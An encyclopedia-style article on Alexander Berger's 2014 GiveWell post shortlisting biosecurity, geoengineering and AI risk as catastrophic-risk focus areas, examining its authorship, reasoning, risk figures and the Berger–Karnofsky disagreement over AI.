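# Open Philanthropy's 2014 post "Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas"

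## Who wrote the post, and what it was for

*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* is a blog post that Alexander Berger published on 26 June 2014, when he worked at GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities. Berger reviewed the large-scale disasters that a new philanthropic project, later called Open Philanthropy, might fund work to prevent, and he named three leading candidates. He put biosecurity first, which covers pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and biotechnology research that someone could use to cause great harm. Geoengineering research and governance came second, mostly concerning proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Potential risks from artificial intelligence came third, though he had considerable doubt about including them.

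Berger uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk that "could be bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. The possible outcomes range from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards, through the end of industrial civilisation, to human extinction. Because the definition depends on long-run effects, a disaster that killed a great many people would not qualify if the world recovered and carried on much as before.

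### Berger's post and Karnofsky's note

Alexander Berger wrote the post, though people often credit it to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. The copy on the funder's website has the byline "By Alexander Berger". Good Ventures, the foundation behind the project, credited Berger when it listed the post on its blog, and credited Karnofsky with the neighbouring posts on US policy. The text also suggests that Karnofsky did not write the post. His one signed contribution is a paragraph in the AI section headed "Note from Holden", where he writes that he finds the cause more promising "than Alexander does".

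The confusion may well go back to Karnofsky's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an account of how his views on AI and other subjects had shifted. There he introduces a quotation with "in June of that year, I wrote" and links to the 2014 post. Both quoted sentences come from his note, so he claimed only his own words, but a reader who follows the link could easily assume that he wrote all of the long post. Another possible cause is a similar post with almost the same title, *Potential U.S. policy focus areas*, which Karnofsky (2014) published exactly four weeks before Berger's. It covered American policy in the same way, and Berger acknowledged reusing much of the language from GiveWell's recent updates on policy.

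An opening line in the GiveWell version of the post explains that "we" means GiveWell and Good Ventures together. "I" means Berger, except inside Karnofsky's note. Berger listed the three candidates in the order he would choose "if I had to pick today", and warned that other GiveWell staff might disagree. The third place for AI is therefore Berger's judgement, not Karnofsky's, and AI is the only cause on which Karnofsky put a disagreement in writing.

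### GiveWell, Good Ventures and their joint project

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. Its main work was and still is recommending charities that serve the global poor and have good evidence behind them. By 2011 Karnofsky was wondering how GiveWell might evaluate ideas that didn't meet those criteria, and that September GiveWell announced a separate line of research called GiveWell Labs.

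The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who planned to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. Karnofsky (2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and a common process for funding requests. Tuna was president of Good Ventures, and Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were co-executive directors of GiveWell. The organisations stayed legally separate, and if they could not agree, each decided about its own resources. Tuna later described the arrangement as an alternative to hiring her own foundation staff, in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy.

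The project has had four names, which makes the older documents confusing. It was still called GiveWell Labs when Berger's post appeared in June 2014. Karnofsky announced the second name that August in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014), partly because the old name left out Good Ventures and partly because the work had moved far from recommending charities. The Open Philanthropy Project was then only a brand, and its staff formally belonged to one partner or the other. GiveWell later edited Berger's post to use the new name, so the current version contains a name that had not been announced when he published it. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy* entry, the project became an independent organisation in 2017 and dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as its post *The Story Behind Our New Name*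 (2025) explains. By then Berger was chief executive, and Karnofsky had left in April 2024.

Berger researched and drew up the post's ranking in 2014. As of May 2013, he had led every investigation of a possible cause that GiveWell Labs had carried out. Karnofsky ran GiveWell with Hassenfeld and wrote many of the public posts about the project's direction. By the end of October 2014, Karnofsky reported in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), Berger had switched to US policy and a colleague, Howie Lempel, was taking over the work on catastrophic risks.

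### The decision for 2014

In March 2014 GiveWell (2014) published its plan for the year. Its top goal was to make "substantial commitments" that year to causes in two categories, US policy and global catastrophic risks. GiveWell called this a stretch goal and saw a "substantial probability" of missing it. It had not fully defined a substantial commitment, but roughly meant that at least one staff member would spend a large part of their time on a cause, that GiveWell would plan to keep this up for several years, and that it would be willing to spend $5–30 million a year. GiveWell thought it could make one to three such commitments per category.

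For catastrophic risks, that works out at between $5 million and $90 million a year. Even the low end was a lot of money for the field. In a review that February, GiveWell had found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year.

*Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* (GiveWell, 2013) explained why a funder might choose causes in advance instead of waiting for good proposals to arrive. It defined a "cause" as a set of problems whose people and organisations are likely to deal with one another, so that judging many of them takes the same background knowledge. GiveWell had looked first for the best charities, then for the best projects, and had found that it could hardly judge a project without knowing the field around it. Its staff already knew the Cochrane Collaboration's work very well, but still felt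 they had to survey the other funders before they had a basic sense of its situation. They had also come to believe that a funder may need to commit to a cause before giving opportunities appear. If that is right, a cause may be able to use money even when few proposals are ready.

Berger needed that last argument because in June 2014, as he admitted, he did not know in any detail what a philanthropist should fund in biosecurity or geoengineering, his first and second choices.

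The post was a nonbinding shortlist. The March plan had divided the goal into three steps: look at nearly all the plausible causes and explain in writing why some were ruled out, study the remaining "contender causes" in depth, and recruit people to work on the causes selected. At the time of the post, Berger was partway through the first step.

In October Karnofsky still hoped to meet the goal, but he saw a reasonable chance of missing it by a couple of months. In March 2015 GiveWell said in an *Open Philanthropy Project update* that it had fulfilled "the spirit" of the goal about a month late. This seems generous, because GiveWell had by then given up the idea of large commitments to a few causes in favour of a longer list of priorities. It was also still looking for a full-time biosecurity hire, and its new target was to be in the late stages of one major grant or hire within six months.

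### The investigations behind the shortlist

The forerunner of Berger's post was a list that Karnofsky published in May 2013, *Possible global catastrophic risks*. Karnofsky had been arguing that economic development tends to make the world better, and he regarded catastrophes as the most worrying counterpoint. He also wanted a catalogue of things a philanthropist might work on. His list had seven entries:

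1. more powerful technology making wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous
2. a natural pandemic
3. climate change
4. a slowdown in innovation
5. scarcity of some key resource, such as oil
6. an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
7. an oppressive government gaining power over much of the world

Artificial intelligence appears only in the first entry, next to nuclear and biological weapons. Karnofsky thought it quite unlikely that any of the seven would cause complete human extinction over the next hundred years or so. One commenter, Pablo Stafforini, suggested that he treat catastrophic risks and existential risks (those that could end humanity) separately, perhaps in different posts. Berger's definition a year later still covered both.

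Innovation, resource scarcity and oppressive government were on Karnofsky's list but were not among the causes that Berger reported later that year as investigated or planned. Geoengineering, Berger's second choice, had not been on Karnofsky's list.

Berger ranked the causes on his list by three criteria that Karnofsky had also applied to US policy. Importance is how much harm a problem causes or could cause, counting both its probability and its scale. Crowdedness is how much attention and money the problem already gets, so a low value counts in a cause's favour. (Open Philanthropy later used the opposite term, neglectedness.) Tractability is how far additional work is likely to reduce the problem. These criteria correspond to three questions GiveWell had been asking about every cause since 2013: what the problem is, who else is working on it, and what anyone could do about it.

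The answers came mostly from shallow investigations, the project's brief first look at a cause. In 2013 GiveWell estimated that one took about 20 hours, although some, particularly the one on climate change, took much longer. The next level of investigation was meant to take around three months. GiveWell had published ten shallow investigations by September 2013 and had nineteen by the following March, across all its categories. It acknowledged that a shallow investigation gave only a basic understanding of the issue, and that reaching high confidence or a real sense of the giving opportunities would take far more work.

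GiveWell had considered an even quicker first pass of 10–12 hours and two conversations with experts, which was part of Berger's update at a research meeting in May 2013. Staff discussed the concern that this might lead them to make arbitrary decisions, "only with more certainty" than if they had done no research. This is a good objection, and it still applies to a 20-hour investigation.

By June 2014 the work on catastrophic risks stood as follows.

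| Stage | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Shallow investigation published | Global catastrophic risks in general; climate change; near-Earth asteroids; large volcanic eruptions; nuclear weapons; antibiotic resistance; biosecurity; geomagnetic storms |
| Work beyond the shallow level | Geoengineering research (a deeper investigation); biosecurity (further conversations) |
| Write-up still to come | Artificial intelligence; disaster shelters (commissioned from Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee) |
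| Hoped for | Nanotechnology; ecological risks from synthetic biology; governance of emerging technology |

Berger described all this as "far from comprehensive". GiveWell had picked causes to study because it suspected other philanthropists neglected them, or because someone in its network had suggested a specific idea. It had also sought out conversations with people who compare catastrophic risks with one another. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and GiveWell had strong ties to it too. Public notes exist for two of these conversations, with Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. GiveWell was drawing its candidates, and some of its advice about them, from a fairly small circle, though that doesn't make the shortlist wrong. Berger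 seems to have been aware of the problem, since he planned to look for more critical views before the end of the year.

He wrote that he and his colleagues had "low confidence in our working assessment", and they had not decided how many causes to take on. Artificial intelligence was the least well supported of the three choices. GiveWell had begun investigating it in January 2014 and had published none of that work by June, so AI made the shortlist with less public research behind it than asteroids or volcanoes, which were left off.

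## How the post compared the risks

### Catastrophic risks as a class

Before comparing individual risks, Berger considered whether catastrophic risks as a group suited a philanthropist. He judged them strong on importance and lack of crowding, but weak on tractability.

Most natural global catastrophes are so unlikely that, by Berger's rough guess, they would kill only hundreds or thousands of people a year on average. He still saw two reasons to care about catastrophic risks. New technologies could make a catastrophe much more likely than natural causes do. A catastrophe could also harm every later generation, so even a small chance of one might matter a great deal, depending on how much moral weight those generations get.

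A week later, in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) broadly agreed that most of the funder's impact might fall on future generations, but he denied that this made catastrophes the clear priority, no matter how much one values the far future. He argued that when nobody can see a reliable way to make an enormous difference, it is reasonable to choose a smaller, more certain one. He still called catastrophic risks a promising area.

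Berger attributed the lack of attention to incentives. Governments and insurers normally protect people against disasters, but they seem to ignore disasters they consider very improbable. Much of the benefit of prevention goes to people not yet born, who cannot hold anyone to account. The rest is spread so thinly among living people that no group has a strong reason to lobby for it. Foundations ought to be better placed to take a long view, as GiveWell board member Rob Reich had argued, yet few of them funded work on these risks outside climate change. Berger took this as a hint that good opportunities might be neglected.

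Governments neglect catastrophic risks, but not completely. Wilson and a co-author, summarising their 2023 paper, noted that governments often leave improbable risks out of national risk assessments. But in 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six catastrophic risks, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at the RAND research institute carried out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024).

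Berger acknowledged that these risks may be hard to reduce, because humanity has little practice with such rare events and may have to get its response right the first time. He added that a funder would struggle to know whether it was reducing the risk at all. He tentatively concluded that the importance of the risks, and how few others were working on them, outweighed these problems. That conclusion is shaky, because a funder can do no good by working on a large, neglected problem it can't reduce. The case for funding this class of risks therefore depends on finding particular ones that money can reduce.

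### Natural and human-made risks

Berger's main generalisation was that human-made risks do more expected harm than natural ones. His argument runs as follows:

1. *Homo sapiens* has existed for several hundred thousand years.
2. If nature posed a high risk of extinction, the species would probably have died out by now.
3. So the natural risk of extinction is probably low, and the data on individual hazards agree.
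4. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are very recent, and people may yet invent something more dangerous, so history is a poor guide to these risks.
5. Human-made risks are therefore the greater worry.

He supported the second step by calculating humanity's chance of surviving 300,000 years if it had a 10% chance of going extinct in every 10,000 years. There are thirty such periods in 300,000 years, so the chance of surviving them all would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Since humanity did survive, the risk was probably lower. The 4% is the chance of survival given a 10% risk, not the chance that the risk was 10%. A risk of 1% per 10,000 years would have left a 74% chance of survival, so human history gives little reason to reject it.

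Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall later did the same calculation more carefully in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They used a cautious 200,000 years for t. Humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long if the rate were above 1 in 14,000 a year, and less than a one-in-ten chance if it were above 1 in 87,000. Berger's rough figure of 10% per 10,000 years is about 1 in 95,000 a year, very close to the 1 in 87,000 bound. Counting the two million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers that bound to 1 in 870,000. The paper's *Author Correction* (2019) lists Open Philanthropy among the funders.

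Berger mentioned "anthropic bias" but did not explain it. A species that has died out cannot study its own record. If science takes a long time to develop, every scientist will find a long history of survival behind them, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. Where the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, the bias loosens their bounds by no more than a factor of about two. This is because, if extinctions were frequent, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. The bounds fail if developing science early is almost impossible, for example because it needs a fixed 195,000 years of preparation. The researchers found this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000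 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

A more serious problem for Berger is that the sum covers only extinction, while his definition of a catastrophe also includes the end of industrial civilisation and even a long slowdown in progress. Seth Baum, whom GiveWell had consulted before the post, made this objection at length in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022). Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global one is far younger. A solar storm that could black out a modern country would have done almost nothing to hunter-gatherers. A disease that once killed a single isolated population, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now travel the world by air. If survivors of a collapse would nearly always rebuild, extinction is the main thing to worry about and the long record of survival is reassuring, but it is much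 less reassuring if they would often fail to rebuild.

Baum's logic is sound, and Berger had partly conceded the point by noting that dependence on shared infrastructure could make some natural risks "somewhat unprecedented". But determining how likely a natural collapse is requires figures for each hazard, not just the general argument.

Chris Corliss, a reader, raised a different objection in the comments. If humanity's long survival shows that the background risk is low, Corliss asked, doesn't it also show that humanity is unlikely to destroy itself? Berger replied that potentially world-destroying technologies are several orders of magnitude younger than the species, so there is no comparable reason to expect technologies such as nuclear weapons to turn out safe. Nuclear weapons were 69 years old in 2014, which is too short a record to show that they are safe. Even if they had carried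 a 1% chance of causing extinction every year, humanity would have had about a 50% chance of surviving that long.

But this shows only that history has not ruled out a high human-made risk. The fifth step needs separate evidence that the risk is high, and there is little of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their strictest bound on natural risk, but the one in a thousand is an assumption. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median guess for extinction by 2100 was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. They warn that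 such answers are probably very unreliable. Berger's conclusion is plausible, and he himself called the comparison "a judgment call".

### The figures for natural risks

Berger's best numbers were for asteroids. A 2010 report by the US National Research Council estimated the yearly chance of an impact large enough for a "possible global catastrophe" at 1 in 700,000, or 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of those was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk came from the untracked 7%, and was 1 in 100,000 per century (7% of 1 in 7,000). NASA believed it had found every asteroid as large as the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs.

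More recent work supports this estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that astronomers have now tracked 95% of asteroids over a kilometre across, and cite a 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit Earth in the coming century. The risk depends on what size of impact counts as catastrophic. Willis and colleagues expect an impact that devastates a country about every 100,000 years, and one that devastates the globe about every 10 million years.

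Comets are harder to detect, and Berger thought they might pose about as much risk as the remaining asteroids. GiveWell's shallow investigation, *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), put the threat from long-period comets lower, at about 1% of the threat from near-Earth asteroids. If that 1% is relative to the asteroid threat before any tracking, comets would pose only about a seventh as much risk as the remaining asteroids.

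Large volcanic eruptions are a much greater danger. Berger wrote that eruptions big enough to cause major crop failures probably happen no more than once every 10,000 years, a chance below 1% per century. GiveWell's earlier write-up, *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013), shows that this is wrong if taken literally. Volcanologists grade eruptions on a logarithmic scale, the volcanic explosivity index. Eruptions of grade 7 or above happen every few hundred years, and the last, Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, is thought to have ruined harvests as far away as New England. Berger's figure fits grade 8 eruptions, which the write-up estimated happen every 10,000 to 30,000 years.

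His estimate for grade 8 eruptions still looks sound. Willis and colleagues estimate that one occurs about every 15,000 years, or roughly a 0.7% chance per century. Whether grade 7 eruptions count as global catastrophes depends on the definition. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, a review that judges risks by human and economic losses, includes them. At one every 400 years, the chance in any century would be about 22%. The world recovered from Tambora, so a repeat might not meet Berger's definition, though a modern economy has more to disrupt.

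He left volcanoes out even though a 0.7% chance is not far below the 1% he would use to describe his leading candidates, and GiveWell knew of no major organisation working to reduce the humanitarian risk. Volcanoes differed from those candidates in that an eruption seemed less likely to alter the course of civilisation, and nobody could prevent one or predict it well. Willis and colleagues still found no credible way to prevent an eruption.

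Geomagnetic storms were the least settled of the risks. An explosion on the sun can throw magnetised matter at the Earth and disturb its magnetic field. The changing field sends currents through long power lines into the large transformers at their ends, which can overheat and fail. Berger cited a consultant who thought that a once-in-200-years storm could cause a "years-long global blackout". Other sources predicted that about 10% of Americans would lose power for between two weeks and two years.

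GiveWell then asked the researcher David Roodman to look into geomagnetic storms. His blog post *Geomagnetic storms* (2015) describes the engineering dispute. John Kappenman, an expert on these storms, feared that one could destroy hundreds of transformers across a continent, and each replacement takes months to build. Engineers at the manufacturer ABB replied that safety equipment would protect the grid by shutting it down. That is roughly what happened in Québec in 1989, when most of the power came back after nine hours.

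Roodman couldn't decide between them, but he could test the statistics. The most quoted estimate gave a 12% chance per decade of a storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859, the benchmark for an extreme storm. Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, argued that the model behind this estimate overstates how common extreme storms are. His own estimate was 0.33%, and he put the chance of an actual catastrophe "well under 1%/decade", partly because the 1859 storm was probably less than twice as strong as recent ones that did little harm. After correcting his method, Roodman (2017), in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, raised the figure for a Carrington-sized storm to 0.70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 11.6%, the top of which is close to the estimate he had criticised. His central figure means one such storm in about 1,400 years,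 while the studies that Baum cites range from one in 100 years to one in 500. The risk is still poorly understood, as Berger rightly said it was.

Antibiotic resistance is an odd fit for a list of natural risks, since people drive it by using antibiotics. Berger set it aside because humanity had lived without antibiotics until about 1940 and had made most of its gains against infectious disease by then. This is a better use of history than the extinction calculation, because the society that managed without antibiotics was already industrial. He also expected others to act as the problem grew. Resistance was not among the six risks in the RAND assessment either.

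### The cases for biosecurity and geoengineering

Berger put biosecurity first because it combined a credible present danger with a more speculative future one. He thought natural pandemics, especially influenza, were probably the greatest current threat, and that new biotechnology could create larger threats in the medium or long term. A funder could work on both in one programme.

This fits poorly with his general argument, since part of the case for his top choice was a natural risk. However, the division between natural and human-made risks is weakest for pandemics, because farming, cities and air travel all affect how diseases start and spread. Baum cites an estimated 1.6% annual chance of a pandemic that kills at least one in a thousand people worldwide, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause extinction.

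The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. The only American foundations Berger knew of that had worked on it were the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which was active at a fairly low level, and the Sloan Foundation, which had closed its programme. He argued that foundations have different incentives from governments, and that a small amount of private money might influence how a government spends a much larger budget. Many of the people GiveWell spoke to thought the country was poorly prepared and saw plenty of room for a new funder. The argument about influence is reasonable, but Berger applied it unevenly. He treated NASA's attention to asteroids as a point against working on them, even though the government was spending only about $20 million a year in that area.

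Corliss also pointed out that the absence of other philanthropists doesn't mean a new one will achieve anything. Berger agreed, saying that their absence suggested there might be overlooked opportunities, but that there might turn out to be none.

Berger gave two arguments for work on geoengineering. First, climate change might prove much worse than expected, and reflecting sunlight could then be a fast response that was cheap in purely financial terms, so it would be valuable to know whether it works. Second, even a small country might be able to afford to try it alone. Countries could want very different things from it, which might lead to conflict, so somebody needed to work out how to govern it. GiveWell's rough survey had found only about $10 million a year in research funding worldwide, mostly from governments. Bill Gates personally supported some of this research, but Berger knew of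 no foundation committed to the field.

The main objection to geoengineering research was that it might weaken the will to cut emissions, which Berger considered a far better policy. He thought this effect fairly unlikely and that research might also help with governance, but he gave little evidence for either judgement. He stressed that the aim was better information and rules, which could make the use of geoengineering more or less likely, and that a shift in either direction could do great good depending on what the research found. Baum and colleagues had described a further danger in 2013. If a pandemic or another disaster forced people to stop reflecting sunlight, temperatures would rise rapidly on top of the original crisis.

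Corliss doubted that geoengineering was neglected, since anyone who divides a subject finely enough will find a part that lacks money. That is a fair warning about using crowdedness as a criterion. Berger replied that none of the major climate funders worked on geoengineering or seemed inclined to start, so the gap was unlikely to close by itself. Corliss also objected that the possibility of a bad surprise isn't enough to justify action. Berger agreed in general, but replied that with the climate it may be too late to avoid the worst outcomes by the time they appear.

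### What set the leading candidates apart

Berger named three features that biosecurity, geoengineering and, more tentatively, artificial intelligence seemed to share:

- more potential for the most extreme direct harm than the other risks GiveWell had studied, apart from nuclear weapons
- a chance of such harm in the next 50–100 years that was very hard to quantify but "potentially reasonably high (1%+)"
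- very little attention from philanthropists

The 1% figure is the least well supported number in the post. Berger showed no calculation for it, and for geoengineering he did not specify whether he meant the risk from the climate itself or from attempts to cool it. The figure is best read as meaning that he could not rule out a risk that large, whereas he could for asteroids.

Nuclear weapons clearly met the test of harm and probably the test of likelihood. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* later estimated the hazard to a civilisation that keeps such weapons on high alert at 0.1–1% a year, or at least 5% over fifty years. Berger passed over nuclear weapons because he considered the field more crowded. His impression was that philanthropists spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security and American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions on climate change, while no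 other catastrophic risk he knew of received as much as $10 million. He ruled out most climate work for the same reason, with the exception of geoengineering.

The decision on nuclear weapons looks less well supported than the one on climate. GiveWell was considering $5–30 million a year for each cause, enough to make it a major funder of work on nuclear weapons. Berger seems to have recognised this, because he listed possible gaps in nuclear funding among the questions he wanted to answer before committing.

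His other questions were about the natural risks. He asked whether research could make large eruptions predictable or help people prepare for them. He also asked how comets compared with the untracked asteroids, and what anyone could do about comets. For geomagnetic storms, he asked how credible the predictions of harm were and whether power companies were ready. He had not yet decided what to fund in biosecurity and geoengineering, but he planned to investigate both more deeply and to announce that GiveWell was interested in funding them.

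## The disagreement over artificial intelligence

Berger gave artificial intelligence only three paragraphs. He wrote that people inside GiveWell disagreed about whether it would become a priority, and that he was not confident it belonged above some of the causes he had passed over. Karnofsky's note, which follows, is more favourable. Both thought expert opinion counted against the cause, because most AI researchers seemed unworried about the most extreme risks, but they disagreed about how much weight a funder should give that. In the comments, Nick Beckstead questioned whether the experts were really so unworried.

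### Berger's case for a small start

Berger reasoned in six steps:

1. Within decades, machines might outperform people in many or nearly all intellectual domains, though nobody can forecast this with confidence.
2. This could bring great benefits. It could also bring unemployment, accidents, crime and "extremely powerful autonomous agents", meaning AI systems that act on their own.
3. Most academic AI researchers seemed not to regard the rapid development of such agents as a substantial risk.
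4. Berger would normally defer to the weight of expert opinion.
5. However, he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported their lack of concern, and some people with strong credentials were taking an interest in the subject.
6. It could therefore be worth funding such an assessment, even if it found that most researchers were right.

He named two dissenters who thought there was already important work to do. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that does mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. The other was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook.

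Many mainstream researchers thought accidents and AI-enabled crime deserved attention soon. This raised Berger's interest, "though not by much", because he considered neither a global catastrophic risk. He thought only powerful autonomous agents "could conceivably be one". A reader, Andrew McKnight, asked whether he meant that such agents were conceivable, that they might arrive soon, or that their rapid development could be a catastrophe. Berger said he meant the last, which is a modest claim because it leaves open how likely the catastrophe is.

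Berger was proposing to fund an assessment of whether AI researchers were right to be relaxed about the risk. It would be fairly cheap, which fits his guess that AI would get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering, and a reassuring answer would free the funder to work on something else. But it would be hard to find someone to write it, because the people best qualified were the AI researchers whose view was being assessed.

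### Karnofsky's case for doing more

Karnofsky found the cause more promising than Berger did "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that there were reasons, including expert opinion, to think little preparatory work was worth doing yet. But he considered the stakes large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". This is an expected-value argument, in which a 1% chance of preventing a disaster is worth as much as the certainty of preventing one a hundredth of the size.

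In his post on the far future a week later, Karnofsky defended choosing smaller, surer benefits. That is compatible with his position in the note if "relatively low" means something like a few per cent, but much less so if it means one in a million. He gave no figure in the note.

He wanted to see "reasonably well-resourced, full-time efforts" to work out how to prepare for major developments in AI, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and he believed that none existed. Figures in the funder's later write-up, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, broadly support this view. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which also studied other risks, had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. People were already working on the problem, but they had little money and few of them came from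 mainstream machine learning.

Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell was trying to find out why so little was happening. The reason could be "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". He guessed that the second was correct, and if so he hoped to make AI a priority.

The first explanation requires well-grounded confidence, a much higher standard than the reasonable possibility required by the second. Anyone who frames the question this way and finds no careful argument for waiting will end up with the second answer. It is fair to ask for more confidence before doing nothing when the stakes are high, but Karnofsky's framing favoured action from the start.

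GiveWell had already begun consulting computer scientists, speaking to Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State between February and April 2014. According to Coefficient Giving, the staff made "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and found the ones they came across largely unconvincing. Many critics were attacking the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, whereas Russell worried about a system that does harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal.

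The staff took seriously one argument for waiting. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so people working nearer the time might understand them better and make early efforts redundant. This was probably the best reason to do little in 2014, and it applies even if the risk is large.

Berger and Karnofsky both thought expert opinion gave some reason to hold off, but neither had seen a convincing public case for the experts' lack of concern, and both wanted mainstream computer scientists to examine the question. They disagreed about what to do before anyone had an answer. Berger deferred to experts by default, so he leaned towards funding an assessment. Karnofsky suspected that the experts had neglected the question and thought that waiting for them could be a very serious mistake, so he wanted people working on preparations full time.

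### The panel Berger relied on

Berger seems to have based his picture of expert opinion mainly on a panel that AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2008. It had 25 members, including its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Mitchell and Dietterich, two of the three scientists GiveWell interviewed in 2014, were also members. The panel's remit included responding to fears that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences. Its members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

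In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers start designing computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

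The chairs' short interim report does not contain that explanation. It gives no probabilities, no count of dissenting members, and no argument against an intelligence explosion. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. A final report was supposed to follow, but AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' report, some briefing slides and a newspaper article. Berger was right that the experts had not made their case in public, and his own main source does not make it either.

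The panel was also less dismissive than his summary suggests. Its members felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for limiting unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. This counts a little against the idea that experts saw nothing useful to do yet.

By 2014 the panel's findings were five years old. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action", but said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. If Selman was right, Berger was deferring to a view that many experts were already abandoning.

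### Beckstead's challenge

On 2 July 2014 Beckstead, whom GiveWell had commissioned to study disaster shelters, asked in the comments whether Berger should qualify his claim about AI researchers. Beckstead cited a survey that had not yet been published. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the survey covered four groups in 2012 and 2013, and that 170 of the 549 people asked replied. Beckstead used the 29 replies from the 100 most cited authors in AI.

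Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that someone eventually builds a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The highly cited group's median answers were 5% and 50%. Beckstead reported 10% as this group's median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, but the published paper gives only a mean for the group, which is 8%. The mean across all four groups was 18%, because the theorists and the people who had attended conferences on general AI gave higher estimates.

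Beckstead multiplied the two medians:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

He took this as a rough estimate of how likely the typical expert thought human-level AI was to lead swiftly to catastrophe, and he considered that risk substantial. The estimate would be higher if it also included catastrophes that developed slowly.

One reason the calculation is rough is that the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. For example, three researchers might put the chance of the fast jump at 5%, 40% and 1%, and the chance of the catastrophe at 40%, 10% and 1%, respectively. The medians are 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, but the researchers' own products are 2%, 4% and 0.01%, with a median of 2%. Other sets of answers would put that median below 0.5%.

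Second, the calculation should use the chance of catastrophe *if the jump is fast*, but Müller and Bostrom asked only about the overall chance. A fast jump is probably more dangerous because it would leave less time to correct mistakes. If an expert put the chance of catastrophe after a fast jump at 30%, the product would be 1.5%, and the expert's overall figure could still be 10%. Beckstead did not explain why he thought 0.5% was more likely to be too low than too high, but the greater danger of a fast jump is the natural reason. He later clarified that he meant too low as a measure of what the researchers believed, and was not judging whether they were right.

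Berger replied that most of the disagreement was about whether to call half a per cent "substantial". He had meant that most credible researchers would call the probability small, and he found it plausible that a majority would put it above 0.1%. He still considered the AAAI panel, "for all its issues", a better gauge of expert opinion than a survey with a 29% response rate. He had read earlier versions of the data, and the argument that non-respondents held similar views had not convinced him.

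He was right to doubt it. To test for bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of the highly cited authors who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, and two answered. Both expected human-level machines earlier than the group's average, which gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that two replies were too few to judge confidently. They also compared only the predicted dates, so the check can't show whether the majority who didn't reply were less worried about catastrophe. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptic from another of the four groups, did refuse on principle, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

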